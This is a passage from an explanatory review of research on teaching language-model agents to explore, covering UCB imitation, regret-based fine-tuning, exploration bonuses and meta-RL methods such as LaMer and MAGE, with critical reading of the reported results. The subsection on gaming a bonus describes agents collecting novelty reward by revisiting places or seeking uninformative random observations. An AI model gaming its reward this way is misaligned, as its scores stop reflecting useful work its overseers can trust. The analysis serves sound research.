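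The models' starting behaviour may be part of the reason. In its first 50 steps, the untrained 3B model chose the arm with the best record 86% of the time, compared with 49% for the 7B model. A model that rarely tries another arm gives RL few examples of successful exploration to strengthen. UCB demonstrations avoid this problem by supplying those examples.

### What the UCB-matching reward left unlearned

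The UCB-matching reward depends only on the final choice, so a reply with faulty reasoning can still earn it. One 7B model ended up using a changed version of UCB, which appeared in 98% of its rationales:

average reward + C × √(log(N + 1) / N)

The real formula uses log t instead of log(N + 1), so an ignored arm's bonus keeps growing. Without that growth, the model can abandon an arm permanently.

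Chen and colleagues found the correct formula in replies from early in training, but often with errors in the square roots and logarithms. These errors led to wrong choices that earned no reward, so the updates made the whole reply less likely, including the correct formula. They call this a failure of credit assignment.

Errors also remained after training when they did no harm. In one reply, the trained model gave an arm with 60 pulls a bonus of 0.040, although its own formula gives 0.26. It also left out the square root for three other arms. It still chose the right arm because that arm's average was more than two points above the others.

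Rewarding a model for copying UCB's choices also gives it only a weak incentive to copy UCB's exploration. UCB chose the arm with the best record in 83% of the first 50 steps, and more often later as its bonuses shrank, so a model can collect most of the reward by greedily choosing that arm every time. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why their model became greedier than its teacher. A later section covers the effects on longer runs.

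### Retraining a model on its best runs

PPO requires access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep private. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, replaced it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI offers to customers as a paid service. Some of them had also developed the regret-loss described in the previous section. That loss is difficult to apply to a model that writes its decisions in words, because regret is a score for the finished decisions and not for individual tokens. Their new method, Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning, uses regret only to select training examples:

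1. A program creates a set of decision problems.
2. The model plays each problem several times at temperature 1, so that the runs differ.
3. The program calculates the regret of each run and keeps the run with the lowest regret for each problem.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce its own replies in those runs, including the reasoning.
5. The updated model plays again, and the process repeats.

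For open-weight models, Park and colleagues used three rounds of 100 problems, with ten runs per problem. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, they used five rounds of 200 problems, with five runs per problem. Training runs had three possible actions and mostly lasted 25 steps, so an open-weight model made roughly 75,000 decisions, compared with millions in the PPO experiments. The team estimates the cost for GPT-4o mini at about 0.5 × T² dollars for runs of T steps, or roughly $310 for 25 steps.

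The method amounts to a simple form of RL in which the best run gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Every reply in the best run becomes more likely, even a poor one, and the model learns nothing directly from the others.

Park and colleagues contrast their use of regret with Schmied and colleagues' use of reward. As they acknowledge in an appendix, the two measures rank runs of an ordinary bandit problem in the same order, because the best possible total is the same for every run. Their trainer therefore does not need to know the best arm for this kind of problem. The distinction matters when an opponent sets rewards in response to the model's choices, since the best possible total can then differ between runs.

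Selecting runs by total reward also favours lucky ones. For the open-weight models, Park and colleagues calculated regret from the rewards the model received, not from the arms' true averages. In their main type of bandit, always choosing the best of the three arms earns about 21 points more over 25 steps than choosing at random. But if each run has its own noise, the luckiest of ten equally good runs would beat the average of the ten by about 17 points. Many of the selected runs may therefore have been lucky as well as good. GPT-4o mini stated a probability for each action, which allowed a less noisy calculation of regret.

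### Results of the iterative method

Park and colleagues tested three kinds of problem: ordinary bandits, bandits whose average rewards drift over time, and problems where the model sees the rewards of all actions after each step. For GPT-4o mini, they had a language model write a realistic setting for each problem, such as a software company choosing between a subscription, a one-off price and a free basic version. The rewards were unrelated to the description, so the model could not succeed by guessing from it.

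They summarise regret with an exponent β, fitted so that regret grows roughly in proportion to t^β. A β of 1 means linear growth, and lower is better. The table gives results for bandits before and after training. The p-value comes from a test of whether final regret was lower after training.

| Model and test | β | Highest regret in any run | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 50 steps | 0.89 → 0.75 | 132 → 49 | 0.44 |
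| Gemma 2 9B, 50 steps, new type of reward | 0.76 → 0.68 | 195 → 172 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, 100 steps, new type of reward | 0.69 → 0.59 | 228 → 187 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini, 100 steps | 0.73 → 0.70 | 173 → 144 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini, 100 steps, new type of reward | 0.77 → 0.70 | 140 → 105 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini, 100 steps, five arms | 0.87 → 0.85 | 425 → 434 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini, 100 steps, drifting averages | 0.96 → 0.91 | 428 → 370 | 0.20 |

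The 2026 conference version of *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes the improvements as "consistent" in its abstract. The exponents all move in the right direction, but none of the p-values is below 0.05. The highest regret is an unreliable measure because it depends on a single run. The evidence for improvement on bandits is therefore suggestive at best, and the effects on GPT-4o mini look small.

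GPT-4o mini had a lower exponent than UCB on its first test, 0.70 against 0.81. This is weak evidence of how well it explored, because Park and colleagues gave UCB a bonus suited to rewards between 0 and 1. Their rewards went up to 10, so the bonus was too small to make UCB explore enough.

Before training, GPT-4o mini kept choosing all the arms about equally often. Afterwards, it tried many arms at first and then concentrated on fewer. Qwen3-8B less often rejected the best action on the grounds that its rewards were unstable, according to GPT-4o mini's classification of the replies.

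Some of the larger gains came on problems where the model saw every action's reward and had no need to explore. Over 50 steps, Gemma 2 9B's average regret fell from 28.5 to 12.1 on one type of reward and from 18.0 to 13.3 on another, but hardly changed on a third (20.6 to 20.5). Over 25 steps, GPT-4o mini improved on all three by 7% to 23%.

The method also failed in some conditions. Training made almost no difference when Gemma 2 9B had to give a probability for each of three actions instead of naming one. The model kept its probabilities close to equal, so it produced no decisive runs that could be selected for training. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved when the prompt contained the full conversation, with β falling from 0.89 to 0.71. When the prompt contained a summary of past results instead, β rose from 0.94 to 0.99. Park and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since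 the training loss fell in the first round and then rose.

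## Adding a reward for exploring

Task reward reinforces exploration only weakly because the benefit comes late. Even after RL fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B left about half of the arms in a ten-armed bandit untried. The problem is worse in tasks where an agent gets no reward until it succeeds. A household robot looking for a mug might sensibly open a drawer and find it empty. If it then runs out of steps, it receives a reward of 0, and the update can make every action in the run less likely, including opening that drawer. An exploration bonus is extra reward that the agent receives as soon as it tries something new, whether or not this helps with the task.

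### How a bonus can change the best policy

With a bonus, the reward used for training becomes

task reward + c × bonus,

where c sets the size of the bonus. A count-based bonus is often 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has met an observation, including this time. The first encounter earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Exact counts are of little use when observations rarely repeat. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a version from 2016 that estimates N from how much a predictor's probability for an observation changes after seeing it again. Other bonuses reward observations that a predictor gets wrong. All of these typically shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

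UCB's bonus has a similar form, but UCB uses it only to choose an arm. In RL, the bonus is part of what the model learns to maximise, so it can change which policy is best. For example, Schmied and colleagues gave their model +1 for each arm it had not yet tried in the current run. The arms' true averages lay between 0 and 1. A first pull therefore earned at least 1 on average, and a repeated pull at most 1. The policy with the highest combined reward tries every arm, even if the last new one comes on the final step, when the model can no longer use what it learns. (The researchers also rescaled the game's rewards, so the exact balance may differ.)

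A bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if no choice can affect its total. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) builds on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who used extra rewards of the form

F = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation),

where Φ assigns a number to each situation and γ is the discount. Without discounting, the terms cancel over a run and leave only Φ(end) − Φ(start), which is the same for every policy if Φ(end) is fixed. Other bonuses can be converted to this form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the conversions work by subtracting all the accumulated bonuses at the last step.

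This correction would cancel the bonus in Schmied and colleagues' setup. Each choice there gets credit for all later reward in the run, so the final subtraction would remove the 1 added for trying a new arm. The language-model methods below use uncorrected bonuses, though some keep the bonus small or give it only in separate runs.

### Seven mechanisms on ten-armed bandits

Schmied and colleagues compared seven ways of getting Gemma 2 to explore:

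- **Try-all:** the program makes the model try every arm once at the start of each run.
- **Epsilon-greedy:** the program picks a random arm 10% of the time, in training and in testing.
- **Context randomisation:** the program shuffles the arms' names at every step, which also checks whether the model simply prefers certain words.
- **Context summary:** the prompt adds each arm's count and average reward to the raw history.
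- **Self-correction:** the model sees its first answer and a request to correct it, then answers again.
- **Self-consistency:** the model writes 16 answers, and the program combines them into one choice.
- **Exploration bonus:** the model earns +1 during training for each arm it has not yet tried in that run.

Try-all lowered regret most, but it does the exploring for the model by forcing it to try every arm. It had already brought Gemma 2 27B close to UCB without RL fine-tuning. For the smaller models, the researchers also supplied a sentence of reasoning for each forced choice, saying that the arm was untried, so that RL could train on it. They kept try-all on during testing, so the result does not show whether a model would continue to try every arm without it.

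With the bonus, the model tried 70% of the arms, compared with about 50% without it, and its regret moved closer to UCB's, even though it received no bonus during testing. Although the bonus rewarded exploration immediately and the combined reward favoured trying every arm, the model still did not fully learn this simple rule.

### Look Before You Leap

Measuring exploration in a simulated house requires deciding what counts as exploring, whereas a bandit's arms are easy to count. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines a list of checkpoints for each environment: places the agent can reach, objects it can find and actions that work there, such as opening a particular drawer. Checkpoint coverage is the share of this list that the agent discovers. A program extracts the checkpoints from the simulator's internal state and looks for matching text in the record of the run,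 so no person or model has to judge coverage.

They used three text environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it on the coffee machine. In ScienceWorld, it does experiments in a simulated house and yard. In TextCraft, it crafts items from recipes that it must discover.

They first told models to explore for up to 100 steps without a task. They then gave each model's findings to the same untrained Qwen3-4B, which attempted the tasks. The last column shows how much the findings changed its success rate, averaged over the three environments.

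| Explorer | Coverage, ALFWorld | Coverage, ScienceWorld | Coverage, TextCraft | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 32.1% | 15.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task-only RL | 11.2% | 15.4% | 11.3% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 29.3% | 20.6% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task-only RL | 32.8% | 12.9% | 10.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 33.7% | 22.1% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% | 38.7% | 57.6% | +2.0 |
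| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 82.5% | +8.6 |

Task-only RL reduced coverage in every case. For Qwen3-4B, the average fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. Part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar instruction, because a model trained only on tasks may not know what to do without a task. In one published ALFWorld run, the task-trained model looked at the room once and said it was done. Claude Opus 4.5 covered most of each environment without the exploration training, so not all language models explore poorly.

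Ye and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models on a mixture of runs, with five task runs for each exploration run. A task run earned 1 for success and 0 for failure. An exploration run earned its checkpoint coverage. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL in which the model attempts the same problem several times, here eight, and each run's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

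If the eight exploration runs averaged 30% coverage with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a run with 50% coverage would have an advantage of +2. The two kinds of run have separate instructions and rewards, so the model never has to give up success on a task to get the exploration reward.

They also tested a procedure called explore-then-act. The agent first explores for a fixed number of steps without knowing its task and writes a summary of what it found. It then receives the task with this summary in its prompt. The table gives success rates for starting the task directly (before the arrow) and for exploring first (after the arrow).

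| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| None | 54.4 → 54.1% | 4.9 → 4.3% | 15.4 → 14.3% |
| Task runs only | 94.4 → 93.2% | 43.9 → 42.6% | 66.8 → 66.5% |
| Exploration runs only | 60.2 → 65.3% | 10.1 → 14.2% | 46.7 → 49.7% |
| Mixed | 96.9 → 98.5% | 45.8 → 47.2% | 70.1 → 73.7% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| None | 30.9 → 28.7% | 5.2 → 4.3% | 34.1 → 30.7% |
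| Task runs only | 84.6 → 84.3% | 54.9 → 53.1% | 82.2 → 83.1% |
| Exploration runs only | 49.7 → 54.4% | 26.1 → 28.9% | 70.3 → 73.1% |
| Mixed | 90.5 → 92.7% | 55.2 → 56.9% | 85.9 → 89.0% |

Training on exploration alone doubled Qwen3-4B's success on TextCraft, although the model was never rewarded for completing a task. Training on a mixture of exploration and tasks did best everywhere, but it beat task-only training by a modest 2.5 to 3.3 points on average when the models started tasks without exploring first. Exploring first added about 2 more points for the mixed models and almost nothing for the task-trained ones, so the extra steps alone do not explain the gain.

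The mixture's direct gain of 5.9 points for Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld may be overstated, because Ye and colleagues chose the five-to-one ratio as the best of several they compared on that same test. The gain was 1.5 points at three to one and 3.3 points at ten to one. With the ratio reversed, to five exploration runs for each task run, the model did worse than with no exploration runs.

The mixed training also changed how the models behaved when they started a task directly. In failed attempts, 63% of the task-trained model's actions were repeats, compared with 25% for the mixed-trained model. The task-trained model never recovered after an error, while the mixed-trained model recovered 20% of the time. In one published example, the task-trained model tried to cool a mug without standing at the fridge, and repeated the same failed command until its 100 steps ran out. The mixed-trained model, which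 had its own summary of the kitchen, finished in seven steps.

When an explorer had only ten steps, another model was less successful at the task with the explorer's findings than without them, however the explorer had been trained. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that many real environments are too large to explore in advance.

### Penalising steps that reveal nothing new

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, give no reward for novelty. They subtract a small amount whenever an observation repeats one from earlier in the same run:

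extra reward = −p if the observation has appeared before, otherwise 0.

They set p to 1/40 of the reward for success. A penalty of 1/10 made training unstable, and 1/100 had no effect.

This is equivalent to a bonus of p for every new observation plus a penalty of p for every step. If all runs had the same length, the penalty would make no difference. But in ALFWorld a run ends when the agent succeeds, so the bonus alone would encourage the agent to look into every cupboard before finishing. With the penalty, it gains nothing by staying longer.

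The penalty also discourages actions that cannot work. Every impossible action in ALFWorld produces the reply "Nothing happens." The first such reply in a run is new, so it brings no penalty, but each later one does, even if the agent tried a different impossible action.

Dupty and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO and this penalty. The model succeeded in 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a description. The best earlier method in their comparison, ProxMO, reached 90.6% and 67.1%, while PPO without the penalty reached 54.4% and 51.5%. The figures for comparison come from other papers, so differences in training could account for part of the gap.

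A controlled experiment on ALFWorld gives better evidence. Two copies of the model trained identically for 100 steps, except that only one received the penalty. Both then played the same 128 runs in scenes from training and 128 in new scenes.

| | Familiar scenes, no penalty | Familiar scenes, penalty | New scenes, no penalty | New scenes, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
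| Steps with a repeated observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited per run | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Runs in which the agent saw the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Errors followed by a valid action | 47.2% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 64.2% |

Each version had only one training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the agent searched more places and repeated itself less, which is consistent with it finding the object more often.

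The explanation is less convincing for WebShop, where 40.8% of the trained agent's steps were still repetitive, compared with 43.3% for GiGPO, another RL method that the researchers ran themselves. Such a small difference seems unlikely to account for a large gain in success.

### Wider training data or a lasting habit

A bonus can lead the model to try more varied actions during training, which gives RL more successes to reinforce. It can also teach the model to explore in each new environment after training has ended. Dupty and colleagues' experiment shows both effects. Over 100 training steps, the penalised model encountered about 116,000 different observations across its games, compared with 85,000 for the other model. At step 50, it had already seen more than the other model but succeeded no more often in its training runs. It began to succeed more often only later. In testing, it still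 searched more widely, including in scenes it had never seen.

Which effect dominates depends partly on whether the program counts novelty over all of training or within each run. If it counts over all of training, opening a drawer that the model has opened in a thousand earlier runs earns almost nothing, even at the start of a new run, when the model doesn't know what the drawer contains. Such a bonus widens the training data and then fades. If the count restarts with each run, the model can always earn the bonus by checking its history for what it has not tried and trying it, which also works in a new environment. Schmied and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and Dupty and colleagues all count within a run. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) compared the two approaches in RL more generally. Counting over all of training worked when the value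 of visiting a place varied little between runs, and counting within a run worked when it varied a lot.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a bonus that could only make the training data more varied. Their agent answered questions by searching a collection of paragraphs, and it earned an extra reward of 0.1 if no other run in the same training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. The agent could not see the other runs, so it could not tell which searches would be new. With 64 attempts per question, it solved 78 of 100 questions that required two linked searches, while an agent trained without the bonus solved 81.

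This is weak evidence that the bonus did harm. A memory conflict on the researchers' computers stopped the run with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000, and the agent without it had also solved 78 at step 850. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the bonus had little to add, because even the untrained model used 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per question.

In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) count novelty over a longer session but also give the agent a compressed memory of it. The agent explores web applications, and a step counts as new if it makes the application run code that has not run before. They had a general-purpose model explore 86 applications, removed everything after the last new step in each run, and fine-tuned a smaller model on what remained. On ten unfamiliar applications, the smaller model triggered new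 code in 20.7 of its 50 steps on average. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the full history and a screenshot, did so in 20.9 steps but used about 22 times as many input tokens.

### How an agent can game a bonus

An agent can collect a badly designed bonus without learning anything useful. If places it has already visited count as new again after a while, it can earn reward indefinitely by moving between a few of them. Tian and colleagues therefore never count the same code twice. Dupty and colleagues compare the exact text of observations, which works in ALFWorld because its replies follow fixed templates. This comparison would fail on a web page that displays the time, because every observation would count as new.

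A bonus can also reward an agent for seeing random observations that teach it nothing. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display. If it skips the inspection, the display stays on and shows random digits and colours after each button press. The agent already knows the odds of each digit and colour, so it learns nothing from them. Yet over 64 steps, a bonus of 1/√N adds up to about 23 for an agent that uses the display and at most about 16 for one that inspects. They prove that with this bonus, the best policy always skips the inspection in runs of 64 steps or more. A reward for surprising observations leads to the same result.

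Rewarding the total information gained about the machine would avoid this problem if the designer could list a finite number of ways the machine might work and add up the gains without discounting. A designer can do this for a small puzzle but rarely for a website or a house.

The bonus can also be too large compared with the task reward. In RL for mathematical reasoning, *CDE* (2025) gives a bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability, but caps it at a fraction of the task reward so that the model does not produce strange answers instead of correct ones.

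Even honest exploration is useful only if the agent acts on what it finds. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of several agent benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. Checkpoint coverage would give full credit for finding the solution, whether or not the agent used it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which an agent is curious only if it builds a predictive model of its surroundings, improves that model through interaction and uses it to choose what to do next.

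Task reward can link finding information to using it, as long as training counts the later benefits of exploring. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train agents across several attempts, so that an agent can use what it learns in one attempt to earn reward in the next.

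## Training across many tasks and repeated attempts

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a model on many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. Within each task, the model's weights stay fixed and it learns from what is in its context. Training counts all the reward from the first action on a task to the last, so an early action gets credit if the information it uncovers leads to more reward later. This can teach exploration without a teacher to imitate or a bonus for exploring.

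RL fine-tuning on bandits is already a simple case of training across many tasks and repeated attempts, because each run uses a new bandit and each pull gets credit for later rewards. Other methods extend this to several attempts at the same task, many kinds of task, or both.

### How a second attempt changes the best choice

Suppose an agent has two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and repeating it gives the same reward as the first try. With only one attempt, A is better because B's average reward is 0.4.

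Now give the agent a second attempt, and let g be the weight of its reward. If the agent tries B first, it finds out what B pays. It then chooses B again if B paid 1 and switches to A if B paid 0, so its second attempt is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average. An agent that starts with A learns nothing and does best to choose A again. The totals are

B first: 0.4 + 0.7g

A first: 0.5 + 0.5g

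Trying B first loses 0.1 in the first attempt and gains 0.2g in the second, so it is better when g is above 0.5. If there is also a third attempt, weighted by g², the agent can use the information twice, and trying B first is better when g is above about 0.37.

Ordinary RL on single attempts corresponds to g = 0 and teaches the agent always to choose A. The training tasks must also have something hidden that stays the same across attempts at one task but differs between tasks. If B's reward changed between attempts, trying B would reveal nothing useful. If B's reward were 1 in every training task, the agent could learn that once and never need to check.

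### The first versions, in 2016

Two research groups published this approach in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used an ordinary RL algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. The network received its last action and reward along with each new observation. Its memory carried over between attempts at the same task and was reset before the next task. Training maximised the total reward over all attempts at a task. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this objective creates an implicit need to explore quickly.

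On new bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned an average of 83.5, compared with 82.4 for UCB and 76.7 for Thompson sampling. On the largest bandits, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, while the Gittins index, a classic method that is close to optimal when the distribution of bandits is known, earned 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one RL had found, as Gemma 2 could when it copied UCB without writing any reasoning.

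*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) showed that such a network can learn to give up immediate reward for information. The network had five pulls on each eleven-armed bandit. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh never gave more than 1, but its exact reward identified the arm that gave 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first gave an average reward of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for a random pick among the other ten.

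The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Searching the other ten arms one by one would earn about 11. Thompson sampling never pulls the informative arm, because that arm is never the best. A model trained to predict the best arm would have the same problem, as in the example of the tiger behind the door. Training on the reward of the whole run avoids this problem.

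The learned procedure depends on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained networks on two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities always added up to 1. The networks did worse on bandits with unrelated arms because they had learned to infer one arm's value from the other's.

### PAPRIKA and ten kinds of task

With language models, researchers can train on much more varied tasks, since the model can read the rules of each one. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, built ten groups of tasks in which the agent has to gather information:

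- four guessing games: twenty questions, guessing a city, Wordle and Mastermind
- two grid games, Battleship and Minesweeper
- diagnosing a customer's technical problem
- solving a murder mystery
- working out the rule that turns one string of ones and zeros into another
- finding the best arm of a bandit

PAPRIKA gives the agent one attempt at each task. Exploration can still help, because a good early question lets the agent finish in fewer turns. Most of these tasks have no known algorithm like UCB for the model to imitate, so it learns from its own best runs.

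Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first played each training task 20 times, or 100 times for Mastermind, where it rarely succeeded. Tajwar and colleagues used a high temperature of 1.5 to make the runs differ. To keep the text coherent, they excluded any word with less than 30% of the probability of the most likely word. For example, if the most likely next word had a probability of 50%, the model could not choose a word with a probability below 15%.

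For each task, they paired the run that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse run, which had failed or taken many more turns. After supervised fine-tuning on successful runs, they trained the model on these pairs with the loss

L = −log σ(β × [d(better) − d(worse)]) − average log-probability of the better run's tokens.

Here d is the change in a run's log-probability since the start of this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Only the agent's words count toward the log-probability, not the game's replies. The first term is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on preferences. It falls when the better run becomes more likely relative to the worse one. This can happen even when both runs become less likely, as long as the worse one drops further, so the second term keeps the better run's probability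 up.

The training data consisted of 17,181 successful runs and 5,260 pairs, or about 22,500 examples. Producing them took the most resources. The stated numbers of attempts on the 8,426 training tasks imply about 250,000 runs.

The researchers therefore also tested a curriculum, which spends more of the runs on tasks that the model can learn from. It measures a task's learning potential as

standard deviation of the scores / average score.

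A task that the model fails every time has a learning potential of zero, since there is no better run to learn from. The curriculum treats groups of tasks as the arms of a bandit and uses UCB to choose among them, with learning potential as the reward. In the game twenty questions, with topics grouped as easy, medium or hard, three rounds of this curriculum beat random selection by 1.4% in average success and by 3.3% in the share of topics guessed at least once in four tries. These gains are small, and someone must first sort the tasks into useful groups.

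### What carried over to new kinds of task

Training on all ten groups of tasks raised Llama's average success rate by 47% of its original level, so a rate of 30% would become about 44%. Practice at long conversations does not explain the gain, because Llama got worse at every group when Tajwar and colleagues instead fine-tuned it on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4.

They then left one group out of training at a time and tested the model on it. In the bandit group, the agent presses one of five buttons 20 times and then names the best one. Training on the other groups raised the share of correct answers from 42.25% to 62.25%. This is clear evidence of transfer, but the model still explored poorly. Pressing each button four times and naming the one with the best average would be right about 76% of the time.

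Rewards earned along the way also did not count, so the model never had to give up a good button to learn about another. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' button task, where every reward counts, PAPRIKA reduced regret when there were few buttons, but this advantage disappeared as the number of buttons grew.

Transfer to Mastermind was minimal. In that game the agent has 12 guesses to find a four-digit code, and after each guess it learns only how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the code but misplaced. A general habit of asking informative questions may not help much if the model cannot work out which codes remain possible.

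### LaMer and learning between attempts

Jiang and colleagues gave the agent up to three attempts at each task, starting from the same position each time. Their method, LaMer, credits an action with

reward in this attempt + g × reward in the next + g² × reward in the one after,

and by default g is 0.6. Success is worth 10 points. Apart from a further discount within each attempt, an action in the first attempt therefore earns 10 if that attempt succeeds, 6 if the second one does and 3.6 if only the third does. The series ends as soon as the agent succeeds.

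After a failure, the agent writes a reflection that identifies its mistakes and proposes a new plan. The next prompt includes the reflection and a record of the failed attempt. The reflection's reward depends on how well the next attempt goes, so the model learns to write reflections that improve that attempt.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with LaMer and with ordinary RL. At each update, ordinary RL used 24 separate attempts per task, while LaMer used eight series of up to three attempts. They tested the trained models on WebShop and two puzzles. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get them stuck because it cannot pull them. In Minesweeper, it uncovers a 6 × 6 grid with three hidden mines. The table shows how often the agent had succeeded by each attempt. The figures for ordinary RL come from GiGPO, the strongest of the four RL methods they tried.

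| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | None | 6.8% | 9.8% | 12.9% |
| | Ordinary RL | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | None | 4.5% | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| | Ordinary RL | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | None | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| | Ordinary RL | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
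| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

Extra attempts hardly helped the model trained with ordinary RL, which tended to repeat itself. The model trained with LaMer gained much more from them, and its attempts were more varied.

Part of the difference comes from memory, because the model trained with ordinary RL did not see its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same records and reflections, its success within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on Minesweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% on WebShop. LaMer was still ahead by 8 to 15 percentage points.

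On Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer's model did worse on the first attempt. It may have given up some early reward for information, but it had also practised first attempts less, with eight per task in each update instead of 24, so the lower scores don't prove that it explored deliberately.

With Llama 3.1 8B, success on Sokoban within three attempts was 20.3% with LaMer and 6.3% with ordinary RL. Most of that gap was already there after the first attempt (17.6% against 5.9%), so LaMer had mainly made the model better at the puzzle. On Minesweeper, LaMer's lead grew more with further attempts, from about 9 percentage points to 23.

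### Reflections, discounts and harder tasks

The written reflections were more useful than the record of what had happened. With only the record in its prompt, the model reached 34.8% on Sokoban, 69.5% on Minesweeper and 89.3% on WebShop. With only the reflections, it reached 56.4%, 80.5% and 92.8%, slightly better than with both. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give shorter, more focused guidance.

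A reflection can apparently help even when its reasoning is flawed. In the paper's Minesweeper example, the model recommends a square because it is not next to any uncovered square, then says it is next to an uncovered square showing a 2. This reflection may still steer the next attempt away from squares the model already tried.

The best value of g was about 0.6 for Sokoban and WebShop, and 0.9 for Minesweeper. Minesweeper hides information that a failed attempt can reveal, so it makes sense to give later attempts more weight there. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible from the start, so a failed attempt shows only that one plan does not work.

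LaMer's model also did better on harder versions of the puzzles. Both models got worse as the researchers added boxes to Sokoban or mines to Minesweeper, but on the hardest boards LaMer's model still led by 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on Minesweeper. The Minesweeper lead was down from 19 points on boards like those in training.

The test on unfamiliar tasks used ALFWorld. The models trained on four kinds of household task, including heating and cleaning objects, and then had to do two new kinds:

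| New kind of task | Untrained | Ordinary RL | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Find two objects and put them somewhere | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

The new tasks are closely related to the old ones, since cooling a mug involves much the same steps as heating one. LaMer led by 22 points on cleaning, a familiar task, and by 23 on cooling, so part of the result may reflect greater skill in ALFWorld generally.

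Training with LaMer also took about twice as long as with ordinary RL, because LaMer has to finish one attempt before starting the next, while ordinary RL can run all its attempts at once.

### Rewarding only the last attempt

Other researchers have since reused LaMer's design. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies it to agents that search for answers, partly because separate attempts at a question can all produce the same wrong answer. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward so that each attempt earns the difference between its score and the previous attempt's score. Without discounting, these differences add up to the score of the last attempt, so earlier attempts can fail without lowering the total. In the two-option example, trying B first would then be worth 0.7 and trying A first 0.5. Yang and colleagues kept a discount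 of 0.6 between attempts, however, so succeeding early still earned more.

They compared MAGE with their own runs of LaMer and GiGPO, again using Qwen3-4B. Their tests included tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker), played against opponents whose habits the agent could learn over several rounds.

| Final success rate | Ordinary RL (GiGPO) | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
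| WebShop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |
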